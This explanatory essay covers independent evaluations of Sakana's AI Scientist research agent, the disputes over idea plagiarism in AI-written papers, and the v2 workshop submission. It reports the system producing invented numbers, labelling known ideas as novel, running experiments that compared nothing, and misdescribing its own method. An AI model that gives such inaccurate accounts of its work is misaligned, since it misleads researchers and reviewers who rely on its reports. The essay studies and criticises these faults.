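# The reception of Joeran Beel's evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist, and how its criticisms have fared

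## What Beel's team tested and what it found

The AI Scientist is a research agent that the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in August 2024 to do machine learning research from start to finish. A research agent is a program built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that carries out several steps of research, such as proposing ideas, running experiments and writing papers. The 2024 release is version 1, or v1, and Sakana released an improved version in 2025. In February 2025, three researchers with no tie to the company published a hands-on test of v1, *An Evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* by Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025). They found faults at nearly every step but still called the system a milestone.

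Joeran Beel heads the Intelligent Systems Group at the University of Siegen in Germany. According to WING's *Assessing the AI Scientist*, he began the project on a sabbatical in October 2024 with Min-Yen Kan, who leads the WING research group at the National University of Singapore. Moritz Baumgart, a third-year bachelor's student at Siegen, did all the coding and ran the experiments.

When Sakana AI announced v1, it said the system automated "the entire research lifecycle", from the first idea to a finished manuscript, at about $15 a paper, and that a built-in reviewer could judge papers with "near-human accuracy". On the same page, the company conceded that v1 could implement its ideas wrongly, compare them unfairly with older methods and misjudge which of two numbers was larger. The technical paper, *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), gave a much longer list of faults and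 advised readers not to take the scientific content of v1's papers at face value. Many of the kinds of fault that Beel's team later reported were therefore already public. But as far as the team knew, nobody outside Sakana had yet systematically tested the system on a problem of their own and counted what went wrong.

### How v1 produces a paper

Before v1 can run, the user has to supply a template: working experiment code that trains a simple baseline model, a script that plots the results, a short prompt with the research goal, and the files that set the layout of the paper. The user also provides one or two seed ideas as examples of the intended direction. Beel's team had at first assumed that a prompt would be enough, and they considered the template a serious limit on the system's autonomy. Sakana had disclosed the requirement, though a reader would hardly expect it from the phrase "fully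 automatic".

Once the template is in place, the language model proposes ideas one at a time, with its earlier ideas in the prompt. For each idea, it writes an experiment plan and scores the idea for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. Beel's team saw no sign that the program used these scores. To check novelty, v1 then sends queries to Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for academic papers, and gets back the titles, abstracts and other details of up to ten papers per query. After at most ten rounds, it labels the idea novel or not novel, defaulting to "novel" if nothing in the results clearly matches.

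An idea that passes goes to Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs on a language model. Aider plans a series of experiments and edits the template's code to run them. When the code crashes, Aider gets the error message and can try again, up to four times. When the code runs, Aider takes notes on the results and plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds. It then writes the paper from those notes, one section at a time, while v1 searches Semantic Scholar again for works to cite.

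In the last step, the Automated Reviewer takes the text of the finished PDF, without the figures, and fills in a review form modelled on the one used by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The form ends with a recommendation to accept or reject the paper.

### The set-up of the test

Beel's team chose a subject from its own field, energy-saving recommender systems. A recommender system is software that suggests films or products to people, and v1's task was to find new ways to make one use less energy. The template contained a standard algorithm, FunkSVD, which represents each user and each film as a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from the two lists. It learns the numbers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adjusting them a little at a time to reduce its prediction errors. The data came from MovieLens-100k, a public collection of 100,000 film ratings. The team used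 80% of the ratings for training and split the rest between validation and testing. The algorithm and dataset are small enough to run without a graphics card. The team used the 13 May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as the language model.

The first of the two seed ideas was to vary the size of the SGD corrections during training, an old technique that the team included only to show the direction it wanted. The second was e-fold cross-validation, which Beel's group had published in 2024. v1 generated ten more, for a total of twelve.

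### Ideas and experiments

v1 labelled all twelve ideas novel. At least four were not: the two seed ideas, a hybrid form of the recommendation algorithm, and micro-batching for SGD, which means making each correction from a small group of examples and is a well-documented technique. For the other eight, Beel and colleagues offer a judgement rather than a literature search of their own. Some might be new within recommender systems, they write, but many just apply a known technique to one more algorithm. The printed abstract of the later version, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* by Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), has "several" generated ideas wrongly labelled, where the abstract on Beel's website has "many".

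The team blames the errors on keyword matching. That may explain the error on micro-batching, which can go by other names, but it is a poor explanation for e-fold cross-validation. Papers using that exact term were on Semantic Scholar, so a plain keyword search should have found them. Either v1 sent poor queries or the model misjudged the results. The novelty check did reject some ideas in trial runs before the main test, and Lu and colleagues report that 18 of 154 ideas failed it in Sakana's own runs with GPT-4o.

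Five of the twelve experiments (42%) never ran to completion, often because Aider kept cycling between faulty versions of the same code. This failure rate attracted notice, but Sakana's was 49% in its three GPT-4o runs, where 69 of the 136 ideas that had passed the novelty check got through the experiment stage. Twelve ideas are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval for five failures in twelve is about 15% to 72%.

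An experiment could also run without crashing and still be worthless, and the e-fold case is the clearest example. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on data it has not seen. In the common k-fold form, a researcher splits the data into k parts and trains the model k times, each time holding back a different part for testing, and then averages the k scores. E-fold cross-validation replaces the fixed k with a number e that the program chooses or adjusts as it goes, to use fewer training runs while keeping the estimate reliable.

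v1 set out to compare e = 2, 3, 4 and 5. In the code that Aider wrote, e stayed at 2 throughout, so the comparison compared nothing. v1 also failed to re-run the k-fold baseline. The results nonetheless made e-fold look like the better performer, which Beel and colleagues call an impossible outcome, because the method can by design save energy but not improve on k-fold's performance. They suspected statistical noise or a faulty baseline. A human researcher might get such a number too. What worried the team was that nothing in v1 treated it as a warning.

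The team also measured how much code Aider added. Starting from a template of 6,260 characters, Aider added 529 characters on average in the first iteration, or about 8%, then 118, 83, 66 and 21. Average growth across the five iterations was under 3%, but in the abstract of the paper's later version, Beel and colleagues mistakenly give 8% as the average for each iteration. The error understates the evidence for their claim that v1 hardly adapts its code after its first attempt. The measure is crude, though, because it counts only the net change in length. If Aider had deleted 300 characters and written 300 better ones, the table would show zero.

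### The seven papers and what they cost

v1 wrote a paper for each of the seven experiments that ran, six to eight pages long. Four of the seven contained wrong or invented numbers. Four had structural faults such as missing figures, duplicated passages or the placeholder "Conclusions Here" where the conclusion should have stood. The median paper had five references, and of the 34 references in all seven papers only five dated from 2020 or later. The e-fold paper cited none of the existing work on e-fold cross-validation. None of the papers gave confidence intervals or significance tests. One presented an algorithm as energy-efficient because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had gone up.

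The whole main experiment, however, cost $42 in OpenAI fees, or $6 a paper, and the team accepted Sakana's figure of $15 as realistic for more demanding work. The team spent 25 hours on the experiment, 15 building the template and about 10 thinking up seed ideas, looking through the output and refining the results. Divided among seven papers, that is the "3.5 hours" per paper that the team reports. This figure leaves out five hours of installation and depends heavily on how many papers come out of one template, since a user who wanted a single paper would still have to build the template first. Beel and colleagues did not have anyone write comparable papers by hand, but they estimate that one would take a student 20 to 40 hours and an experienced researcher 10 to 20. From these estimates, they conclude that v1 is 3 to 11 times faster.

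### The Automated Reviewer

The Automated Reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers. The team agreed that they should be rejected, but agreed less with the reasons given. A common criticism in the reviews was that the research used a single small dataset, which was true but resulted from the template the team had supplied. The reviews didn't mention the worst problems, such as missing sections and flawed results.

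The team tested the Automated Reviewer on ten human-written papers from OpenReview, a website where conferences post submissions together with their reviews. Human reviewers had accepted five and rejected five. The Automated Reviewer rejected nine, and the only one it accepted was a paper that humans had rejected. These figures imply that it rejected all five papers that humans had accepted, but Beel and colleagues write in their preprint that it rejected four of them.

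Beel's result is more consistent with the claim of "near-human accuracy" than it may seem. Lu and colleagues had tested the reviewer on 500 submissions to ICLR 2022, another large machine learning conference. With one sample review in the prompt, GPT-4o decided to reject 76% of the papers that humans had accepted and 96% of those that humans had rejected. At those rates, one would expect between eight and nine rejections in a set like Beel's. The near-human figure comes from a different rule, which ignores the model's decision and counts a paper as accepted if the model gives it an overall score of at least 6. Under that rule, the reviewer rejected only 39% of the papers that humans had accepted. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers, was 65%, against 66% for human reviewers in an experiment at NeurIPS 2021.

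Beel's team describes the plain recommendation as the reviewer's output, so the team probably counted that. If so, the small test's result matches Sakana's own table, and the company's headline claim holds only for a version of the reviewer with an adjusted threshold. The seven rejections of v1's papers would also carry little information, since this reviewer rejected almost everything it was given.

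### How far the evidence reaches

The team acknowledged that it had used one dataset, one research field and one template, with fixed seed ideas. It also used only one language model, which was not the best available. Lu and colleagues had already reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the best papers with v1, followed by GPT-4o. A stronger model might have produced better manuscripts, though perhaps not more of them. In Sakana's runs, 63 of the 146 ideas that Sonnet had labelled novel failed at the experiment stage, about the same share as in Beel's test.

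SIGIR Forum, a periodical for researchers in information retrieval (the study of search), published the evaluation in its *June 2025* issue. The contents page lists it under "Opinion Papers", and according to the periodical's *Statement of purpose*, contributions are unrefereed unless otherwise indicated. This form of publication suits the scale of the work, which is best read as a careful case report. The e-fold example alone is enough to show that v1 can make certain mistakes, but the study cannot establish how often v1 would make them in another field or with another model.

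### A student's work, and a milestone

The team judged the papers to be on a par with the work of an "unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". It thought they would probably be rejected by any reputable conference, but might pass as coursework if the instructor did not look closely at the code. Sakana's researchers had rated their system one step higher, at the level of an early-stage researcher who can execute an idea competently without fully understanding why it works. Beel and colleagues saw little practical value in tools like v1 for now. They wanted publishers to reject papers generated entirely by AI and to review that policy regularly. They also proposed a competition in which reviewers would judge AI and human papers blind.

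The team also credited v1 with doing something new. A few years earlier, no program could have produced a complete manuscript, even a bad one, for a few dollars. The team coined the term Artificial Research Intelligence (ARI) for where it thought this was heading, meaning AI whose research cannot be told apart from human research. (The first preprint used "Artificial General Research Intelligence", which the team later shortened.) It thought Sakana had implicitly claimed to have reached ARI, and that v1 fell short but was a substantial step towards it. The definition leaves open which humans the AI should be compared with. The team thought a hurried reader might already mistake v1's papers for a student's, but it did not test this with blind readers.

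Beel's team is confident that later systems will reliably generate ideas, run complex experiments and draft good papers with little human oversight, mainly because the underlying language models keep improving. The team describes the faults as "technical hurdles rather than fundamental barriers" but gives no date for overcoming them. Lu and colleagues, who made v1, had predicted much the same. But the test could not support the forecast, since it looked at one model at one moment. The forecast is also in some tension with another passage in the preprint, where the team calls v1's inability to assess its own results "a fundamental limitation".

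Beel has since stood by both the criticism and the praise. In an August 2025 post, the Intelligent Systems Group (2025) described the system as "both flawed and remarkable". Beel (2026) called the evaluation "an eye-opener" and urged recommender-system researchers to build their own autonomous laboratory before other fields left them behind.

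## How the evaluation was covered, repeated and drawn into a dispute over copied ideas

Beel and colleagues posted their evaluation as a preprint on 20 February 2025. Two days later they replaced it with a version that shortened "Artificial General Research Intelligence" to ARI but kept the title's question of whether ARI was "Wishful Thinking or an Emerging Reality". For SIGIR Forum, they removed both ARI and "Wishful Thinking" from the title, which now ended "Bold Claims, Mixed Results, and a Promising Future?" They left the figures in the abstract unchanged but added the word "currently" to its statement that manuscripts from v1 of the AI Scientist match the work of an unmotivated undergraduate.

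The June issue seems to have come out late. The citation record on Beel's website dates it to October, and the team uploaded a preprint with the new title on 15 October. The evaluation was still a preprint when *Nature* wrote about it in August.

### Press and citations

Much of the publicity came from the team itself. Beel's page for the paper offers a 21-minute podcast about it generated by Google's NotebookLM, and WING summed up the project as having found "positive use cases, but also weaknesses that need much handholding". The main press coverage was a *Nature* news feature by the journalist Ananya, "What counts as plagiarism? AI-generated papers pose new risks". Ananya talked to the team for an hour, but the feature was about plagiarism, so it used Beel's test as one source among several and left out most of the test's results.

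Some later writers have repeated only half of the verdict. Enago, a company that sells editing services to researchers, uses only the negative half in a guide on whether AI can be an author. It notes that the Automated Reviewer rejected all seven of v1's papers and concludes that a system which "cannot reliably judge its own work" is not an author. The example supports this argument poorly, because Beel's team agreed that all seven papers deserved rejection. The reviewer's poor results on human-written papers would have been better evidence of unreliability.

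A student paper from Siegen reports the verdict more fully, including the low cost and the "meaningful first step" as well as the failures, but gets two numbers wrong. It gives the 3.5 hours of human work per paper as running time, and it repeats the abstract's mistaken figure of 8% for the growth of the code in each iteration.

### A student repeats the test

That paper, Artur Papoyan's *AI Scientist in Practice*, is a small replication from 2025. Papoyan ran eight experiments with v1, and three failed. All five ideas that Papoyan checked for novelty were already known, but v1 had labelled four of them novel. The five finished papers had a median of four references, mostly from 2009 to 2017. One paper on batch sizes had an irrelevant citation to the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Each paper cost about €9 to produce, and none included a test of statistical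 significance.

These numbers are close to Beel's. Papoyan presents the work as an independent replication, but it is independent only in a narrow sense. Papoyan was a student at Beel's university, the write-up is on the website of Beel's group, and the test used the same task, data and version of GPT-4o. If v1 does worse on this task than on others, or if that version of GPT-4o was unusually weak at it, both tests would have the same bias.

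The sample is also tiny. Three failures in eight give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 76%. Pooling the two tests gives eight failures in twenty, and the interval is still about 19% to 64%. Papoyan judged novelty from a general knowledge of machine learning, without a systematic literature search. That is probably good enough for an idea like changing the batch size, which textbooks cover, but less so for the other ideas.

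Papoyan reports that Aider changed between 0% and 0.3% of the code per iteration, compares this with Beel's supposed 8%, and takes it as a sign of excessive caution. If the template was about as long as Beel's, 0.3% is roughly 19 characters. That is enough to change a setting but hardly enough to add group lasso, a method for switching off whole groups of a model's parameters, which one of the five papers reports testing. Either the measure missed some of the edits or that paper described an experiment that the code never ran. The second possibility would be a worse fault than any Papoyan lists, and it would resemble the e-fold comparison in Beel's test.

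The replication makes it less likely that Beel's team got unusually bad runs by chance. It provides almost no evidence of how v1 would perform in another field or with a better model.

### The complaint in *Nature*

Beel's criticism of the novelty check raises the problem of idea plagiarism, which means reusing another author's method without credit, even where no text is copied. This happens if v1 labels a known method as new and then writes a paper about it without citing its source. The team's own test only touched on this problem. v1's paper on e-fold cross-validation came close, since it cited none of the existing work on the method, but Beel's team had supplied the idea.

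Researchers in the *Nature* feature complained that they recognised their own work in AI output. Byeongjun Park described an AI-generated manuscript whose methods closely resembled Park's own, though not closely enough to count clearly as plagiarism. The Sakana team said that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions common among human authors. This responded to the charge of plagiarism but did not address Beel's findings on failed experiments and invented numbers.

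Beel told *Nature* that it is simplistic to reduce originality to an algorithmic search. Search engines overlook relevant work, and tools that compare texts by meaning are still poor at judging whether two ideas are the same. Kan said that the tools are here to stay and that "We need to find the right way of using them". WING's *What counts as plagiarism?* reproduces that quotation. Debora Weber-Wulff, a plagiarism researcher in Berlin, was the most pessimistic of the three about enforcement, saying that copied text is often detectable but idea plagiarism is almost impossible to prove, and that AI will make the problem worse.

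### Thirteen experts look for copied methods

A single complaint like Park's cannot show how common the problem is. The feature's main evidence for that was *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), a study in which two researchers at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru had 13 experts examine 50 research documents written by AI. They posted the study three days after Beel's first preprint.

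The study was partly a response to a surprising 2024 result. Si and colleagues had asked experts to rate research proposals without telling them which came from a language model, and the experts rated the model's proposals as more novel than the human ones. Gupta and Pruthi suspected that those experts had missed borrowed ideas because nobody had asked them to look for any, so they told their own experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source.

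Only ten of the 50 documents came from v1, all of them papers that Sakana had chosen to showcase. Four more were sample proposals that Si's team had published. Gupta and Pruthi generated the other 36 with a slightly cheaper version of Si's program, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of twelve topics in natural language processing, the program wrote 500 short ideas, removed near-duplicates to leave 138, expanded these into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament of paired comparisons. Its last step, a plagiarism check much like v1's novelty check, removes only about 1% of proposals.

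Twelve of the experts each received five proposals on a topic they knew well and scored three of them. They used a scale from 1 to 5:

| Score | Meaning | Documents, including unconfirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches, step for step, that of one or two earlier papers | 9 |
| 4 | Much of the method is a mix from two or three earlier papers | 9 |
| 3 | Decent similarity to some existing methods, but no exact match | 16 |
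| 2 | Slight resemblance, mostly novel | 14 |
| 1 | Completely novel | 2 |

Gupta and Pruthi counted a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism. In each such case they emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score in light of the reply. Seven documents ended with a confirmed 5 and five with a confirmed 4, for a total of twelve out of 50, or 24%. Including the cases in which they could not reach the source's authors raises the total to 18, or 36%. Beel, describing the *Nature* feature, gave the share as "up to a third", presumably a loose rounding of the 36%. The 24% is the better figure to quote because it includes only cases that the source's authors confirmed.

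The higher figure could still be nearer the truth. Gupta and Pruthi think their result is probably a lower bound, because the experts had limited time and could easily have missed a source. In the published version, they also note that 32% of the ideas partly overlap with earlier work. Those ideas scored 3, and adding them to the plagiarism figure would be a mistake, because many respectable human papers would get the same score.

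### Why the novelty checks miss them

Gupta and Pruthi then tested whether software could catch this kind of copying. They had GPT-4o rewrite 480 existing papers as new proposals that disguised their sources, a task Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused. The test should have been easier than real cases, because each proposal copied a single paper and added little.

They tried GPT-4o and Claude, both alone and with Semantic Scholar. They also tried the commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin and an academic search system called OpenScholar on 36 papers each. None was accurate enough to rely on. The language models did adequately only when given the source paper alongside the copy, so the main difficulty is finding the source paper.

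Beel's team blamed v1's wrong novelty labels on keyword searches. These results partly support that explanation, since the checks mostly fail at the search step. But OpenScholar, which compares passages by meaning across 45 million papers, also fell short. Replacing v1's keyword search with a more modern one would probably help, but the results give little reason to think it would be enough.

### How solid is the 24%?

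Reviewers for ACL, a leading conference on natural language processing, disagreed sharply about the study. One thought it might deserve an award, while another wanted it revised and resubmitted. The area chair who weighed the reviews suggested *Findings*, the conference's less selective companion volume. ACL instead published it in the main proceedings and gave Gupta and Pruthi an Outstanding Paper award.

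The critics' main worry was that people who are told to look for plagiarism will find it. Gupta and Pruthi replied that the task is like looking for bugs in a program, where a person who assumes there are bugs will find more of them, and anyone can then check whether each one is real. The comparison is limited because whether two methods are "the same" is much more a matter of judgement than whether a program crashes. The people who checked had also written the older papers, so they had something to gain from confirming that their work had been copied.

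Gupta and Pruthi consulted a source's authors only when a document had first scored a 4 or a 5. In the published counts, six of the 18 documents with a reply dropped to a 2 or a 3 after this consultation, which put them below the threshold. That is a substantial correction, and it makes the remaining twelve more credible.

A second weakness concerns the showcase documents from Sakana and Si's team, which matter most here. Gupta, the first author and one of the 13 experts, scored ten of them in an early phase of the project and gave six a 4 or higher. These scores went into the total after the source authors had replied, so up to half of the twelve confirmed cases could depend on an initial score from someone with a stake in the result. Sakana and Si's team had also chosen which documents to showcase, and the experts chose which three of their five proposals to score. The 24% therefore mostly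 describes Si's program, with one language model and in one field, and is not an estimate of how often v1 copies.

### Do human authors do the same?

The Sakana team's reply relies on a comparison with human-written papers, but the study included none. After a reviewer objected to this, Gupta and Pruthi used existing peer reviews of 990 human-written papers from four conferences in 2016 and 2017 as a substitute. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick out every passage in which a reviewer raised a concern that amounted to plagiarism on Gupta and Pruthi's scale. The share of papers with such a concern ranged from 0.8% at ACL 2017 to 6.3% at ICLR 2017.

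The two rates come from very different searches, so the nearly fourfold gap between AI documents and the conference with the highest rate doesn't show that AI documents are that much more likely to contain a copied method. Gupta and Pruthi's experts often spent more than an hour on one document, looking only for its source. An ordinary reviewer has a whole paper to judge and mentions an overlap only if one comes to mind. Given human papers and the same instructions, the same experts would surely have found more than 6%, but whether they would have reached 24% is unknown. A fair test would mix human and AI proposals, hide which is which and have the experts search all of them equally hard.

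The Sakana team is right that human authors miss related work, and a missing citation in a survey of related work is a common oversight. The defence is weaker for a score of 5, which means that the entire method corresponds to an earlier one. A human author who submitted such a paper would be expected to explain the overlap, even if the reinvention was honest. One of the ACL reviewers made a similar distinction, saying that it may be acceptable for a person to forget or reinvent earlier work, but not to take an idea without crediting it. It is hard to tell which of these a language model has done, since the earlier paper may well have been in its training data.

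Gupta and Pruthi also answered that even if AI and human authors copied equally often, AI makes such papers far cheaper to produce, so reviewers would have to deal with many more of them. At $6 to $15 a paper, this is a reasonable concern.

The dispute over human authors matters less for Beel's criticism than for the charge of plagiarism. Beel's team said that v1's novelty check passes known ideas as new, and this criticism would be true even if every human researcher did the same. Gupta and Pruthi's results support it with more documents, more experts and a different language model. They also found that a similar check in another program had let copied methods through, so the weakness is not limited to Sakana's code.

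Scientists at Northwestern University and the US National Institutes of Health argue in a *Nature Machine Intelligence* commentary that people who use AI in their research writing are responsible for giving proper credit, according to Northwestern's summary, *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026). If software cannot catch copied ideas, users of v1 would have to search for them themselves, which would take considerable work. Gupta and Pruthi's experts often needed more than an hour per document in fields they already knew, and Beel's estimate of 3.5 hours of human work per paper does not include such a search.

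## The workshop paper, the Nature article and the response of conferences

Beel and colleagues thought their proposed competition, with blind review of AI and human papers, could become viable "within the next few years". Within weeks, Sakana AI reported a small test of this kind. It had sent three papers by a new version of its system, the AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at ICLR 2025, and one had scored above the usual acceptance threshold.

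Sakana AI announced the result in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). In April, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) followed with a technical report, *The AI Scientist-v2*, which describes the new system and the test, including some details that the announcement left out.

### How v2 runs experiments

v1 took the user's template and built each edit of the code on the one before, so a wrong turn early on could spoil everything that came after it. v2 needs no template, and it explores many versions of an experiment side by side.

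The AI Scientist-v2 starts from a broad topic. Its language model drafts something like a short grant proposal, with a hypothesis and a list of experiments, before any code exists. It can query Semantic Scholar while developing the idea, whereas v1 did so only once the idea was complete. It then writes its own experiment code and, where it can, downloads public datasets from Hugging Face, an online library of models and data.

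v2 runs its experiments in four stages. It first gets a minimal version to run, then tunes the settings until training is stable on at least two datasets. It runs the main experiments in the third stage, and in the fourth it removes or changes one component at a time to see how much each contributes.

Within each stage, v2 builds a tree in which each node is one version of the experiment, stored with its code, results and any error messages. The language model writes a plan and a program for the node, and v2 runs the program. If the program crashes, v2 marks the node as buggy. Otherwise, v2 plots the results, and a second model that can read images inspects the figures. v2 also marks the node as buggy if legends are missing or plots are misleading.

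v2 then picks several nodes to extend at once. With a fixed probability it picks a buggy one and tries to repair it. Otherwise it takes the most promising working node, as judged by a language model from the scores, the course of training and the plots, and tries to improve it. The best node at the end of a stage becomes the starting point of the next. v2 also repeats the best experiments with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run), so that it can report averages and standard deviations.

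Several of these changes bear directly on Beel's complaints. Version 2 no longer uses the template. When a program fails to run, v2 loses only one branch of the tree, whereas v1 could lose the whole experiment. The repeated runs give at least a basic measure of uncertainty, which was missing from all seven papers v1 produced in Beel's test.

The search is less able to catch the kind of fault Beel's team found in the e-fold experiment, where the code ran without errors but compared nothing. A node counts as working if its program finishes and its figures look right, so an experiment that runs smoothly but measures the wrong thing can still get through. If the mistake raises the scores, the search may even be more likely to select it.

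### Three papers among 43

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited negative results and unexpected findings in deep learning and received 43 submissions, including the three by v2. The organisers told reviewers in advance that some papers might be AI-generated, without saying which, and let them decline to review such papers. Sakana had agreed with the organisers and the ICLR leadership to withdraw any AI paper that succeeded, because researchers had not yet settled whether such work belongs in the scientific record.

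Two of the papers fell short. The third, "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization", received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions.

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as a sum that mixes operations one has only practised separately. Regularisation adds a penalty to the quantity that a neural network minimises during training, to push the network towards solutions with some desired property. v2's hypothesis was that penalising abrupt changes in the network's representation from one input symbol to the next would help the network generalise. v2 tested this by training an LSTM, an older type of network for processing sequences, on artificial arithmetic expressions. The penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes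 made learning worse. Performance was worse with more complicated expressions, with or without the penalty.

v2's original idea had been much more ambitious. It listed two standard benchmarks for compositional generalisation, a translation task, a task of turning questions into formal queries, and a comparison with rival methods. The finished paper had only the arithmetic.

The reviewers liked the clear account of why the method had failed. They wanted a better explanation of why it was expected to work, and tests on other kinds of network and other tasks. Sakana published the two reviews it had permission to share. One reviewer, who gave a 6, chose a confidence level that meant, according to the form, that the reviewer had "quite likely" not understood central parts of the paper.

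### What the reviewers missed

Yamada and colleagues examined the paper and its code themselves and found more serious problems than the reviewers had. About 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. This is a serious flaw in a paper on generalisation, which should measure how a network handles expressions it has not seen. A network can answer familiar test items from memory, so the test may not have shown an improvement even if the penalty had produced one.

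The paper also misdescribed its method. An LSTM first turns each symbol into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then uses it to update a running memory, called the hidden state. v2 applied the penalty to the embeddings, but Yamada and colleagues warn that readers might think it applied to the hidden state. The reviewer who gave the paper its highest score, a 7, made this mistake when summarising the method.

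The paper had smaller faults too. One caption misdescribed a graph, and the text contradicted another figure, in which a version of the network with an attention mechanism (a component that lets it weigh different parts of the input) clearly beat the plain LSTM. That version's perfect accuracy dropped significantly when the team made the task harder. The paper also credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. Beel's team had noticed v1 relying on the same textbook and took this as a sign that the system was poor at finding relevant literature.

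Yamada and colleagues nonetheless called the paper "technically sound" and a borderline accept for the workshop, which seems generous given the overlap. Workshop reviewers usually judge the manuscript and seldom go through the code, so they could hardly have found that problem. Many of the worst faults Beel found in his test were also in the code and the experiments, so a good score from reviewers who read only the manuscript is weak evidence that v2 has overcome them.

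Sakana anticipated the objection that a workshop welcoming failed ideas was an easy venue. It replied, rightly, that science needs somewhere to publish negative results. But a negative result is informative only if the experiment could have come out positive, and the overlap makes that doubtful.

### What "passed peer review" means here

The paper never got a final decision, because Sakana withdrew it after the reviews and the organisers skipped the meta-review, in which they weigh the reviews and decide. Sakana's announcement acknowledged that a meta-reviewer could in theory have rejected the paper, while the technical report states without that caveat that a human paper with these reviews would have been accepted. The technical report is probably right, since a place in the top 45% means about 19th out of 43, and even at an acceptance rate of 60% the workshop would have taken about 26.

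The workshop's high acceptance rate is a better reason for caution. Sakana put acceptance rates at 60–70% for workshops like this one and 20–30% for the main conferences. At a 70% rate, an average author who submits three papers can expect about two acceptances, and has a 97% chance of at least one if the decisions are independent. The AI Scientist-v2 had one of its three papers accepted. Sakana's researchers also reviewed all three by the standards of the main ICLR conference and concluded that none was good enough.

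People also made several choices before the reviewers saw anything. v2 first generated about twenty ideas from the workshop's theme. The team then changed the prompt to steer it towards practical fields such as finance, agriculture and public health, and got about twenty more. The team picked three of these roughly forty ideas. v2 ran the whole process several times for each, with different random seeds, and the team read the resulting manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea. Yamada and colleagues write only of "multiple" runs, so it is unclear how many finished papers the team chose from.

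The announcement was less complete. It said that people had supplied the topic and picked the three best papers, but not that they had also picked the ideas or changed the prompt.

Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They stress that nobody edited the code, the results or the text, and that they could have avoided the last round of selection by sending every manuscript to the workshop. This is a fair defence of the claim that v2 wrote the paper, but it does not show how reliable v2 is, as they acknowledge. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, and left its success rate for later work.

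The comparison with a professor is also a partial concession to Beel. His team's most basic complaint about v1 was that it could not assess its own results. In the workshop test, people made the most important assessment, which was telling good manuscripts from bad ones. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, a talk at the same workshop, Yamada named the time needed to verify the system's output as one of the remaining challenges.

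One of Beel and colleagues' lesser-known recommendations was that every AI-generated study come with a log of its prompts, code changes and abandoned runs. With such a log for the workshop test, readers could have counted the manuscripts Sakana discarded and seen how much selection there was.

Sakana later called the experiment the "Turing Test" of science, but the reviewers were scoring papers, not trying to tell machine from human as the judges in a Turing test do. The experiment therefore only partly meets Beel's idea of Artificial Research Intelligence, which is research that nobody can tell apart from a human's. It shows that v2, with human help in selecting papers, could write one that reviewers rated about as highly as a typical workshop submission. The v1 papers in Beel's test were well below that level, so this is real progress, although nobody has run the two versions on the same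 task under the same conditions.

### Who was first?

Sakana claims to have had the first fully AI-generated paper pass peer review, but according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, a group called the Autoscience Institute said that ICLR workshops had accepted papers by its system earlier. In a footnote to its announcement, Sakana discusses an unnamed group, apparently the same one. It objects that people wrote the related-work sections of that group's papers and polished their language, and that the papers were accepted through a track for very short papers with lower requirements, although their reviewers had on average recommended rejection.

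Another company, Intology, claimed that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at a more demanding venue, the main proceedings of ACL, the conference that published Gupta and Pruthi's study of copied methods. Intology's people did more of the work than Sakana's, checking the results before submission and handling the correspondence with reviewers. Which system came first depends mostly on how much human help one allows. Sakana's rule, which its own experiment satisfies, is that people may choose among outputs but not edit them.

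### The *Nature* article

In March 2026, *Nature* published an article by Sakana and its academic partners covering both v1 and v2. Some of the publicity left out the qualifications. UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), a news release from the University of British Columbia, where several of the researchers worked, announced that an AI could now carry out research from start to finish "all without the assistance of humans". A year earlier, The Decoder's *AI generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal* had reported that people provided the topic and selected the papers.

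Sakana itself was more careful about the system's limits. In its summary of the article, it lists naive or underdeveloped ideas, trouble with methodological rigour and complex code, and hallucinations or obvious mistakes such as inaccurate citations and duplicated figures. Most of these faults resemble those in Beel's report, including the duplicated figures. Beel did not necessarily influence Sakana, because Lu and colleagues had already conceded similar faults in 2024. The developers still saw these problems after redesigning the system and using newer language models.

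Two of Beel's criticisms have no clear counterpart on the list. The first is that v1 passed off known ideas as new, which is different from saying that its ideas were naive. v2 still relies on Semantic Scholar to check for novelty, and Gupta and Pruthi found that the main difficulty in such checks was locating the source. Searching earlier may help v2 drop a known idea sooner, but only if the search turns up the right paper. The second criticism is that the system could not recognise its own bad results.

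Outside researchers were not very impressed. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student would surely get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70% of submissions. Maria Liakata, who works on natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, saw no real novelty in the approach. She expects the future to lie in systems whose work people can scrutinise and contribute to.

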